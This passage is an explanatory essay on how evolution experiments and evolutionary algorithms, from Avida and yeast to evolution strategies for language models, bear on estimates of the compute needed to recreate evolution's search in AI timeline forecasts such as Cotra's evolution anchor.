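The 8-fold and 1,000-fold treatments differ by only about 14% in number of births, but the 1,000-fold treatment has more than three times as many generations. Bacteria from the 100-fold and 1,000-fold treatments ended up significantly fitter than those from the 8-fold treatment, even though the harsher dilutions had discarded far more of their variety. An earlier theory by Wahl and colleagues had predicted that the 8-fold treatment would do best.

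Simulations helped explain why the prediction failed. Wahl and colleagues had assumed that useful mutations are rare, and in simulations with a very low mutation rate, an 8-fold dilution was indeed best. If a useful mutation takes 200 days to appear, losing it to dilution is a serious setback. With the much higher rate estimated from Lenski's experiment, the best dilution over 150 days was 100-fold. At that rate, hundreds of useful mutations arise every day, so losing most of them matters less than giving the survivors time to spread. Whether more variety or more generations would speed up adaptation therefore depends on which is scarce.

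Extra generations also had limited benefits. The 1,000-fold treatment had 50% more generations than the 100-fold one, but their fitness did not differ significantly. In 1,500-day simulations, populations with one to about 17 generations a day made similar fitness gains over the last 500 days. Diminishing returns probably explain part of this, since less fit populations still have larger improvements available.

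The 2-fold treatment could not test the theory, because changing the dilution had also changed what selection favoured. Its bacteria were about 24% fitter than the ancestor under their own routine but only 6% fitter under the 100-fold one. With only one doubling a day, starting to grow quickly after each transfer may matter more than growing fast, and half of the old medium stays in the flask, along with any waste in it. If such a small change in routine can alter which traits selection favours, counts of organisms and generations from different environments are only roughly comparable, and natural environments vary far more than these flasks. Growth on glucose is also a much simpler trait than a nervous system, whose parts have to develop and work together.

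### What sex changes

Sex weakens clonal interference because offspring can inherit useful mutations from both parents, as in MacKay's model. Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so the two can be compared directly. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, compared evolving yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex, at normal and altered mutation rates and in stressful and mild environments. The yeast went through 300 generations of ordinary cell division, and the sexual populations also had 11 rounds of sex. They concluded that sex helped adaptation by separating useful mutations from harmful ones in the same genome. Without sex, a useful mutation that arises in a poor genome usually disappears with it.

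Most animals reproduce sexually, so the logarithmic rule for asexual yeast probably understates how much a large population helped them. The rule may be more accurate for worms that mostly fertilise themselves, such as *C. elegans*, and for bacteria that rarely exchange genes.

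## Experiments with evolutionary algorithms on computers

Researchers who run an evolutionary search on a computer can record every evaluation, every generation and all the computation it uses. They can also restart the same population with a different fitness function, which nobody can do with the history of life.

### Why budgets are in evaluations

An evolutionary algorithm gets information about its problem only from the scores of its candidates. The number of scores is therefore a rough measure of how much evidence the algorithm had, whatever computer it ran on, so researchers usually state the size of a search in fitness evaluations. Evaluations also tend to take most of the computation, so total computation rises with the number of evaluations as long as each one takes about the same amount.

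Counting tests and counting computation can give different results when researchers compare methods that do different amounts of work in each test. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used an evolutionary method to train networks to play Atari video games, and compared it with published results for A3C, a method based on gradient descent. The evolutionary search used a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as the 320 million A3C used. But both methods took about the same amount of network computation, because A3C also has to work backwards through its network to calculate how each weight affected the result.

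### Digital organisms

Richard Lenski, who founded the twelve *E. coli* populations, has also studied evolution in software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), he, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time. Each program's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. A population held 3,600 organisms, and each new organism replaced an existing one. A run lasted about 15,900 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

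An organism got extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if it could compute any of nine logic functions. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processing speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

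When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU did, none of 50 populations evolved it.

The unsuccessful populations tested more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, and went through more generations, because their genomes tended to be shorter and they reproduced faster. Populations in both groups were the same size and used the same amount of computation. Every run lasted 100,000 time units, and the average organism executed 30 instructions per unit, so each population executed about 10^10 instructions. The unsuccessful populations failed because their fitness function rewarded only the final result.

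The simpler functions mattered because EQU reuses their parts. In the population that Lenski and colleagues analysed most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. But no particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of them, with ten populations each, and 124 of the 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU. The difference from the 46% that evolved it when every simpler function was rewarded could be chance.

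Even though intermediate steps were rewarded, not every mutation on the way to EQU was an improvement. In the same closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability.

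Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that can be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a fair answer for their purpose, but it leaves open how often such steps were available in the evolution of intelligence. The result also doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without them, since 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per run. It does show that we can't infer much about the chance of success from the number of evaluations unless we also know what is being rewarded.

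### Moving towards the better copies

Avida's organisms live or die individually. Most recent work on evolving large neural networks uses *evolution strategies*, a family of methods from the 1970s that pools the results of a whole generation. The version that Salimans and colleagues used at OpenAI works as follows:

1. Start with one network, whose parameters (all its adjustable numbers) form a long list θ.
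2. Make *N* copies and add different random noise to each, so that copy *i* has parameters θ + σε*ᵢ*. Here ε*ᵢ* is a list of random numbers and σ sets how large the changes are.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its score, *Fᵢ*.
4. Change the original network by adding α/(*N*σ) × Σ *Fᵢ*ε*ᵢ* to its parameters, where α sets the size of the step. Discard the copies and repeat.

If copies in which a certain weight went up score better on average than copies in which it went down, the sum in the last step is positive for that weight, and the update raises it. All the other weights in each copy change too, which adds noise to the comparison, but the noise averages out with enough copies.

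Low-scoring copies are as informative as high-scoring ones here, because the update moves away from the noise that was added to them. Each copy still affects the next generation only through its score, just as an organism affects the next generation only through its offspring.

This makes the method easy to spread over many machines. Each machine can regenerate the others' random noise from a shared seed, so the machines only need to exchange scores. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on an 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On simpler simulated robots, the method needed between 0.3 and 8 times as much simulated experience as a strong gradient-based method to reach the same final performance.

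### Thirty candidates or a million

The networks in these early experiments had at most a few million parameters, and many researchers assumed that the method would be hopeless for language models with billions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They tested only 30 copies per generation for 500 generations, a total of 15,000 candidates per model.

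The evolutionary method raised one three-billion-parameter model from 10% to 60.5% of answers correct. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and adjusts it by gradient descent, raised the same model to 32.5% at best with the same number of sample evaluations. The evolutionary method usually needed less than a fifth of the sample evaluations to match reinforcement learning. But these results come from one narrow game, and Qiu and colleagues tried only a small grid of settings for reinforcement learning.

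Running a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of text. If every candidate answered the 200 training questions at 500 tokens each, one evaluation of a seven-billion-parameter model took roughly 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP and the whole search roughly 2 × 10^19. These estimates exclude the language model's earlier training. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training on ten trillion tokens would have taken about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as the search.

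Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went to the opposite extreme and used very large populations. These are slow on graphics processors (GPUs) because each copy of the model needs its own noise for every weight, and moving those numbers in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the thinnest version stores 16,384 random numbers per copy instead of 67 million. All the copies share the original weights, and each adds a small correction. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it.

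The researchers used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576 candidates. No one had done this with such large populations before. The model has about 4.9 million parameters, according to their formula. One generation at the largest size contains 70 times as many candidates as a whole run by Qiu and colleagues. But each candidate reads only 100 characters of a single text before the next update, and this reading takes about 10^9 integer operations per candidate.

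The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a similar-sized network trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. The evolutionary search used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Gradient descent calculates the effect of every weight from one run forwards and one backwards, while the evolutionary search estimates them from the scores of a million noisy copies. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones.

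EGGROLL did better against gradient-based methods when the model had already learned a lot. It reached 35% accuracy on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 23% for reinforcement learning given the same hardware and time. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, that run could have used at most about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

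### Why billions of parameters need not take billions of tests

If 30 copies are enough for a model with billions of parameters, the number of parameters cannot be what sets the number of evaluations. Yet there is a good theoretical reason to expect that it would. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates how accurately a finite population estimates the best direction. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, the variance of the estimate is proportional to *mn* + 1, which is essentially the number of weights. (EGGROLL's thin matrices add little to this, about 0.05% for the 8,192-square matrix.)

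Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example of why a larger network need not be harder to train. A model predicts a quantity from a list of inputs, with one weight for each input. If every input is listed twice, the model has twice as many weights but can make exactly the same predictions, and with smaller noise and smaller steps the search proceeds exactly as before. The difficulty depends on the *intrinsic dimension* of the problem, which is roughly how many independent directions of change affect the score. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better.

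Noise in the other directions makes the estimate inaccurate without making the network worse. A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that fitness is a smooth hill, that *D* directions matter about equally and that every step has the best possible size. The squared error in those directions is about *D*/*N* times the squared signal, so the progress made in one generation, as a share of what a perfect estimate would allow, is

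1 / (1 + *D*/*N*) = *N* / (*N* + *D*).

If all seven billion parameters of a model mattered equally, 500 generations of 30 copies would make about two-millionths of the progress of a single perfect step. Since Qiu and colleagues got large improvements, *D* must have been far smaller than seven billion for their task. If it were 1,000, the same run would be worth about 15 perfect steps.

Qiu and colleagues' measurements of the weights fit this explanation. After training on Countdown, most of the models' weights had changed by about as much as they would have in a random walk, although the models had become much better at the game. Most of the change was apparently harmless noise. They suggest low intrinsic dimension only as a possible reason for their success with small populations, and did not measure it.

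Earlier training probably helps make *D* small. A language model that can already do arithmetic and follow instructions may need to change in only a few ways to play Countdown well, whereas a random network has nearly everything to learn. This would explain why Sarkar and colleagues needed large populations only when they started from scratch.

### When a language model writes the variants

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs using changes written by a language model, rather than the random changes used in evolution strategies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system then picks earlier programs from its database and gives them to language models, which write modified versions.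 It compiles and scores these versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. To keep the programs varied, it can divide them into separate "islands" or preserve good programs of different lengths and complexity.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as a fitness function and the language model's edits as mutations, and reports new mathematical constructions found with the system. These mutations are very different from copying errors. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of working code and can make changes that have some chance of helping, so the search can waste far fewer evaluations.

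Counting evaluations leaves out the computation and human work that made the good proposals possible. In an invented but plausible run, a model with 10^11 parameters proposes 10,000 programs and processes 10,000 tokens for each. Writing the programs takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. If the model was trained on ten trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 300,000 times as much. Many searches can share that training, so it would be wrong to count all of it toward one run, but a search that started without a trained model would have to do that training first. The training data also contain solutions that people found, and FLOP counts leave out the work of finding them.

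People also contribute during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months of significant effort discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the evaluator rewarded, until the system produced valid solutions. This is unsurprising after the Avida result, since a change to the fitness function can decide whether a search succeeds, and the experts were looking for the right one by hand.

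Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that also combines islands with language models. It equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beats two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. The comparison with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve is more informative about search efficiency because all three systems had matching budgets and configurations. AlphaEvolve's published runs may have used a different number of evaluations.

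### Many at once or one after another

The humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes because 1,440 processor cores divided up the evaluations in each generation. Extra machines can shorten each update but not reduce the number of successive updates. In the game of Pong, for instance, the method took around 100 updates to converge.

A larger population can reduce the number of generations needed, up to a point. The formula for progress per generation implies that a population of size *N* needs a number of generations proportional to 1 + *D*/*N*. Each generation takes *N* evaluations, so the total number of evaluations is proportional to *N* + *D*. Increasing *N* therefore reduces the generations but increases the evaluations, and no population size minimizes both.

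| Population | Generations needed | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| *D*/100 | 101 times the minimum | 1.01 times the minimum |
| *D* | Twice the minimum | Twice the minimum |
| 100 × *D* | 1.01 times the minimum | 101 times the minimum |

Below *D*, doubling the population nearly halves the number of generations, so the total number of evaluations rises only slightly. Above *D*, most of the extra evaluations are wasted. Ordinary gradient training has the same trade-off between the number of examples in each update (the batch) and the number of updates, and machine-learning researchers call the turning point the *critical batch size*.

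Large populations help evolution strategies more than they helped Desai's asexual yeast, where clonal interference made the speed of adaptation rise only with the logarithm of population size. An evolution strategy combines useful changes from all its copies in one network, so the changes don't have to compete.

To find where larger populations stopped helping their small language model, Sarkar and colleagues varied the population from 16 to 1,048,576 and the number of texts used for each update from 4 to 1,024. With only four texts, increasing the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference, but with more texts the larger population did better. They needed about one text for every 4,096 candidates to get nearly the best result from a population. By this rule, the 16 texts in their main experiment were enough for a population of about 65,000, and the million-candidate run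 would have needed 256 texts. The largest useful population therefore depends on how much information the tests provide, as well as on the network.

The number of successive steps does not always limit the search. In the Countdown comparison with equal hardware and time, EGGROLL did better than reinforcement learning with fewer updates (618 versus 915), because it could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. Changes to the algorithm can also reduce the number of evaluations per step. Salimans and colleagues tested each piece of noise twice, once added and once subtracted, to reduce the variance. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* proposes comparing each copy with the average of the others instead, which requires only one evaluation for each direction.

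The table compares the searches, assuming 500 tokens per answer for language models. The last row is the invented example from above. Later papers disagree about the population Salimans and colleagues used for Pong. Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, and Qiu and colleagues give 10,000.

| Search | Evaluations | Generations | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital organisms, all functions rewarded (Lenski and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^7 genotypes | About 16,000 | About 900 instructions |
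| Digital organisms, only EQU rewarded (Lenski and colleagues) | 2.2 × 10^7 genotypes | More than with all functions rewarded | About 500 instructions |
| Pong (Salimans and colleagues) | 10^5 to 10^6 | About 100 | One game |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters (Qiu and colleagues) | 15,000 | 500 | 10^15 FLOP, for 200 answers |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters (Sarkar and colleagues) | Up to 630,000 | 618 | 10^12 FLOP, for one answer |
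| Programs written by a language model (invented example) | 10,000 | Depends on how many edits build on earlier ones | 2 × 10^15 FLOP, plus running the program |

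## The compute an engineered search would need under each measure

The accounting identity (evaluations × length of each test × FLOP/s during the test) gives the computation engineers would need to repeat evolution's search on computers. Engineers can estimate the number of evaluations from the history of life, but they choose the length of each test and the size of the brain. Depending on these choices, totals based on the same history range from 10^31 to 10^55 FLOP.

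### Four totals from one history

Only the 10^41 total in the table is a published estimate. The others are calculated from round numbers. A billion generations is near the middle of the range for our line of descent since the first neurons, and 10,000 candidates per generation is an assumption. As before, a human life takes 10^24 FLOP.

| What the engineers run | Evaluations | Length of each test | FLOP/s during it | Total (arithmetic) |
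|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal life, with nematode-sized brains | 10^31 | 10^6 seconds | 10^4 | 10^41 FLOP |
| The same number of lives, all with human brains | 10^31 | 10^9 seconds | 10^15 | 10^55 FLOP |
| A billion generations of 10,000 human lives | 10^13 | 10^9 seconds | 10^15 | 10^37 FLOP |
| A billion generations of 10,000 short tests of human-sized brains | 10^13 | 1,000 seconds | 10^15 | 10^31 FLOP |

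Counting organisms can raise the estimate because nearly all the organisms were tiny. Suppose an engineer assumes the search requires 10^31 candidates and wants to judge each one by how well it thinks as a human adult. Each candidate then requires the 10^24 FLOP of a human life instead of the 10^10 FLOP of a worm's life, which raises the total by a factor of 10^14.

Counting generations can lower the estimate because it does not fix the population size. Ten thousand candidates in each of a billion generations make 10^13 evaluations, which is 10^18 times fewer than the number of animals that have lived. Even with the extra computation for human brains, the total is 10,000 times below the neural tally.

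The generation count implies less computation than the neural tally only if the search needs fewer than 100 million candidates per generation. The tally of 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^17 human lives, or 100 million in each of a billion generations. Our ancestors may well have been more numerous than that. The earlier guesses of a billion to ten trillion animals per generation give 10^18 to 10^22 evaluations, which would take 10^42 to 10^46 FLOP if every animal had a human brain and lifespan.

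### Brain size along the way

Nobody would simulate a human-sized brain in every generation from the first nerve nets onwards, because almost all of the computation would be wasted on genomes that specify only a few dozen nerve cells. The neural tally is based on the opposite assumption, that the average brain over the whole history was as small as a worm's. Cotra left the model's size open. She thought a training run of 10^41 FLOP might use a very large model at about 10^18 FLOP/s, a smaller model with far more data than current trends suggest, or a model that grows during the run, as animals' brains did over evolution.

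Letting the brains grow over the generations reduces the total by a factor of roughly a thousand. Suppose that in most of the billion generations the brains are no bigger than a mouse's, and each is run at 10^12 FLOP/s for a one-year test. With 10,000 candidates per generation, these tests take at most 3 × 10^32 FLOP. Suppose also that the last ten million generations are primates, whose lives take a tenth as much computation as a human's, and that the final 240,000 generations have human brains. The primates add 10^34 FLOP and the human brains about 2 × 10^33. The total is about 10^34 FLOP, compared with 10^37 for human brains throughout.

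Nearly all of this computation is in the last 1% of the generations. Skipping the first 500 million years would therefore save an engineer a great deal of time but almost no FLOP. In the neural tally, the computation is spread over the whole period because the population of tiny animals hardly changes.

### Whether 10,000 candidates are enough

The total of 10^37 assumes as many generations as nature had but a much smaller population. If evolution succeeded within a billion generations only because its populations were large, a smaller population would need more generations. The earlier evidence about the effect of population size is conflicting.

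In the theory that Desai, Fisher and Murray tested on asexual yeast, cutting a population from 10^12 to 10^6 makes adaptation about four times slower. On that theory, engineers could replace a trillion animals per generation with a million candidates and run four billion generations instead of one billion. That would take 4 × 10^15 evaluations, or 4 × 10^39 FLOP if each evaluation uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime (10^24 FLOP).

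The rule for evolution strategies is less favourable. The number of generations is proportional to 1 + *D*/*N*, where *N* is the population and *D* is roughly the number of independent directions of change that affect the score. If *D* is a billion and the natural population was also a billion, cutting the population to 10,000 candidates multiplies the number of generations by about 50,000. The total becomes 5 × 10^41 FLOP, slightly more than the neural tally. If *D* is only 1,000, the same cut adds about a tenth to the number of generations. Nobody has measured *D* for the evolution of a brain, and the sexually reproducing populations we descend from follow neither rule exactly.

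### How short a test can be

The difference between 10^37 and 10^31 FLOP comes entirely from the length of the test. A test of a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, may be long enough to show whether a candidate can solve a puzzle, but not whether it can learn a trade.

Cotra considered a mixture of horizon lengths in her estimates for ordinary training. One of her simple models uses lengths from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the one before. A fixed share of the training goes to the shortest length, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with whatever is left going to the longest. The average length is about 4.4 years if the share is a fifth and 15 minutes if it is four-fifths.

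With 10^13 tests at 10^15 FLOP/s, an average test length of 4.4 years gives about 10^36 FLOP, and an average of 15 minutes gives about 10^31. Even under the lower estimate, about five million tests would last a whole human life. That estimate requires skills that a candidate shows in seconds or minutes to mostly carry over to longer tasks, so that very few full-length tests are needed. The people Cotra consulted disagreed about this, and she ended up very uncertain herself.

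She also pointed out that a long task doesn't always require running the brain for a long time. A candidate might act only at the beginning, after which the engineers run the simulated world alone until they can see how the candidate's decisions turned out. This reduces the computation if simulating the world takes much less than running the brain.

### The Genome Anchor as a count of evaluations

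The *Genome Anchor*, another hypothesis in Cotra's forecast, comes close to counting evaluations. It assumes a model with only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, and a horizon of about five years, which Cotra chose to match the time between generations in our evolution.

Five years at 10^16 FLOP/s takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than a human brain-lifetime. Her median total therefore pays for

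3 × 10^33 ÷ (1.6 × 10^24) ≈ 2 × 10^9 evaluations,

or between two and three for each byte of the genome. By this arithmetic, the Genome Anchor takes about as much computation as a search that tests 10,000 human-like candidates in each of 200,000 generations.

But Cotra took this number from ordinary neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. In gradient descent, one data point can indicate how every parameter should change, while one life in an evolutionary search gives a single score. An evolutionary search could therefore need many more than two billion evaluations for a genome of the same size.

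Cotra distinguished two ways of reading the hypothesis. Someone might claim that researchers could quickly design a model with a genome-like description. She was quite sceptical of this, for several reasons:

- Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, and the genome-like model would have to perform millions. Cutting the number of parameters that far takes specific knowledge of how the model should be built, which is closer to programming it by hand than to training it.
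- A design with so few parameters would greatly reduce the computation that training takes. If it were easy to find, researchers would probably have used it already for language, games and images.
- Even with the right way of turning a genome into a brain, gradient descent might not be able to search through the possible genomes. Other methods would probably need more data for each parameter.

The genome could also guide estimates of how much of an ordinary network's training has to consist of long tasks. Cotra found this more plausible but still doubted it, because it implies that teaching a model to learn new skills should be cheap. Her example was a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain that has to learn new video games as fast as a person can. Training it on one hour-long game for each byte of a mouse's genome would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have cost about $2.25 million in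 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models, but none could yet learn a complex game within minutes. Their failure is evidence about the methods of 2020, and it bears more on gradient training than on evolutionary search.

For someone who thinks genomes are the right thing to count, the Genome Anchor is a more natural starting point than the evolution anchor, and its compute estimate is almost 10^8 times smaller. But it takes its number of trials from the wrong kind of learning, and correcting that would require an estimate of how much information about a genome selection gets from a single life.

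### Elapsed time

A million processors working for a day can perform the same number of FLOP as one processor working for a million days. The two are very different for an evolutionary search, because generations have to happen in order.

A billion generations of 32 years each, run one after another, take about 32 billion years. If the simulated brains run 1,000 times faster than living ones, the search still takes about 30 million years, however many computers the engineers have. To finish in a year, the brains would have to run about 30 billion times faster than living ones. Even if a network needed only one pass (one complete calculation from inputs to outputs) per second of simulated life, it would have to complete 30 billion passes per real second, while a modern processor's clock ticks only a few billion times per second.

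Cotra encountered a milder form of the problem with ordinary training. She expected her long-horizon hypothesis to work only with thousands of passes per second, because training would otherwise take too long.

Shorter tests help with time even more than with computation. At the same thousandfold speedup, a billion generations of 1,000-second tests would take 32 years, which is long for a project, though people have finished longer ones.

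Engineers who test whole lives have to use many candidates over few generations instead. In ten years at 1,000 times life speed, they can run about 300 generations. Fitting the Genome Anchor's two billion evaluations into that time takes more than six million candidates per generation. Whether such a search would work depends on how far parallel tests can replace successive ones. In evolution strategies, increasing the population stops helping much once it exceeds *D*. Beyond that point, more hardware can't make up for the missing generations.

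### Savings in evaluations and savings per evaluation

Nature did not design its search to save computation, so engineers could presumably do better. The proposals affect different factors in the total.

| Saving | Proposed by | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller populations | Cotra | Evaluations per generation, possibly at the price of more generations |
| Cleaner tests of ability | Cotra | Evaluations |
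| No repeats of mutations that always kill | Shulman and Bostrom | Evaluations |
| Predictions from similar mutations | Shulman and Bostrom | Evaluations |
| Selection for intelligence only | Shulman and Bostrom | Evaluations |
| Graded tests that lead past dead ends | Shulman and Bostrom | Generations, and so evaluations |
| Tests that cover less than a whole life | Shulman and Bostrom | Computation per evaluation |
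| Simple artificial surroundings | Shulman and Bostrom | Computation per evaluation |

Smaller populations could reduce the required compute by a very large amount, but the totals for 10,000 candidates per generation already include this reduction, so someone who starts from 10^37 FLOP can't subtract it again.

Cotra's argument about noise is easier to put into numbers. Suppose one animal's genes give it a survival advantage over another that is a tenth as large as the usual effect of luck. Each genome would need to be tested over about 200 lives before the difference between their averages was as large as its random error. If a cleaner test reduced the effect of luck tenfold, two lives each would be enough. The number of lives needed therefore falls by the square of the reduction in noise. A real population doesn't repeat tests in this orderly way, but weak selection amid a lot of luck has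 a similar effect, because useful mutations often disappear by chance and have to arise again.

Selection for traits other than intelligence may be the largest source of waste in evolution's search, though nobody has measured it. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection often works against intelligence, because a better brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. An engineer can leave the drawbacks out of the fitness function. If only a thousandth of all selection on our ancestors was for how well they thought, selecting for that alone might reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of up to 1,000. The saving would be smaller if intelligence grew out of traits that evolved for other reasons, such as good eyesight or grasping hands.

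Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they are referring to their own range, which goes up to about 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Taking five orders of magnitude off Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^36, and taking off ten leaves 10^31, about the same as a billion generations of short tests. Taking off 25 would leave 10^16, which a human brain performs in ten seconds. That is too little for even one 1,000-second test of a human-sized candidate, which takes 10^18. The largest savings are possible only from the highest starting points, where much of the computation goes into simulating each neuron in great detail.

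All these totals would rise if evolution's success on Earth was lucky, as Shulman and Bostrom warn it may have been, because a reliable rerun might have to simulate many planets.

### How far away the totals are

The largest training runs with public estimates used far less compute than any of these totals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known run. That figure is more than a year old. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it in September 2025, in a question about whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. These are outside estimates, because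 companies often keep the true numbers secret.

According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table shows how long it would take to reach each total at that rate, starting from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The last column uses a slower rate that Shulman and Bostrom gave in 2012 for ordinary computers, a tenfold increase in power about every 6.7 years. All the waiting times are calculated by assuming that the growth rate stays constant.

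| Search | Total | Years at fivefold growth a year | Years at tenfold growth every 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion generations of short tests | 10^31 FLOP | 6 | 26 |
| Genome Anchor | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 9 | 43 |
| A billion generations of human lives | 10^37 FLOP | 14 | 66 |
| Neural tally | 10^41 FLOP | 20 | 93 |
| Human brains for every animal that has lived | 10^55 FLOP | 40 | 187 |

Fivefold annual growth can't continue for close to 20 years, because it comes not only from better chips but also from companies spending more on each run and training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training times, and says that overall growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends. The projection of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028 already implies growth of only about fourfold a year. The slower column is closer to what engineers could expect on a fixed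 budget.

### What the choice of unit changes in a forecast

In Cotra's model, the choice of unit would hardly affect the median date, because the evolution hypothesis has a weight of 10% and its compute estimate is already the largest of the six. Raising that estimate from 10^41 to 10^55 FLOP would instead change the late end of the distribution. Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century in the 10% of cases where even the evolution anchor's computation is too little. At 10^55 FLOP, the evolution hypothesis would also be out of reach this century on any plausible trend, so the probability of no transformative AI by 2100 would be closer to 20%.

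A lower total would conflict with the other hypotheses. Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis, for example, has a median of 10^38 FLOP for training a neural network. If engineers could succeed with 10^37 FLOP by imitating evolution, 10^38 could not be the minimum they need. Cotra gave this as one reason for not lowering the evolution anchor. The evolution hypothesis is meant for people who think our methods are worse than ordinary gradient training, so it would be odd if it required less computation. A ceiling of 10^31 FLOP would contradict every hypothesis with a higher median, and these together have more than half the weight. Few people would accept that on the basis of an untested assumption about 17-minute tests.

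The effect on dates also depends on how fast computation becomes available. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective compares Cotra's forecast for effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms, to later data. She expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. Closing the gap between 10^37 and 10^41, four orders of magnitude, would take about seven years at the rate she expected and four at the actual rate. But the algorithmic part of this growth comes from better ways of training neural networks, and it is unclear how much these would reduce the computation an evolutionary search needs.

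### Forecasters' verdicts

Few forecasters now rely on the evolution anchor, but their reasons seldom concern the unit it uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole method was flawed. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculations irrelevant, just as people learned how to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. On this view, an upper bound from evolution tells us almost nothing, since people will find a different method long before they have enough compute to repeat natural selection. Alexander found that no such paradigm change had happened by early 2026. He still thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, because Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would work early or researchers would find something else.

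The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually have enough computation for any method, even one as absurd as simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander thought this was unfair to the model as a whole, but it is a reasonable complaint about the evolution anchor, whose date depends almost entirely on how long the growth in computation can last.

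Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. His argument is about how engineers will search, so it doesn't settle how much searching nature did. The lower weight moves some probability from very late dates to earlier ones.

Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed such criticisms in 2023 and added their own estimate. They adapted Ege Erdil's calculation from Earth's energy budget by replacing the best efficiency physics allows with that of a human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. The lower figure is about five times smaller than Cotra's bound of 10^41, a difference equal to about one year of growth at the recent rate. They also advised readers to be sceptical of the framework, partly because they found the conversion of FLOP into intelligence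 abstract and strange. Their summary table of criticisms doesn't include a recalculation in organisms or generations, which could have moved the bound by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

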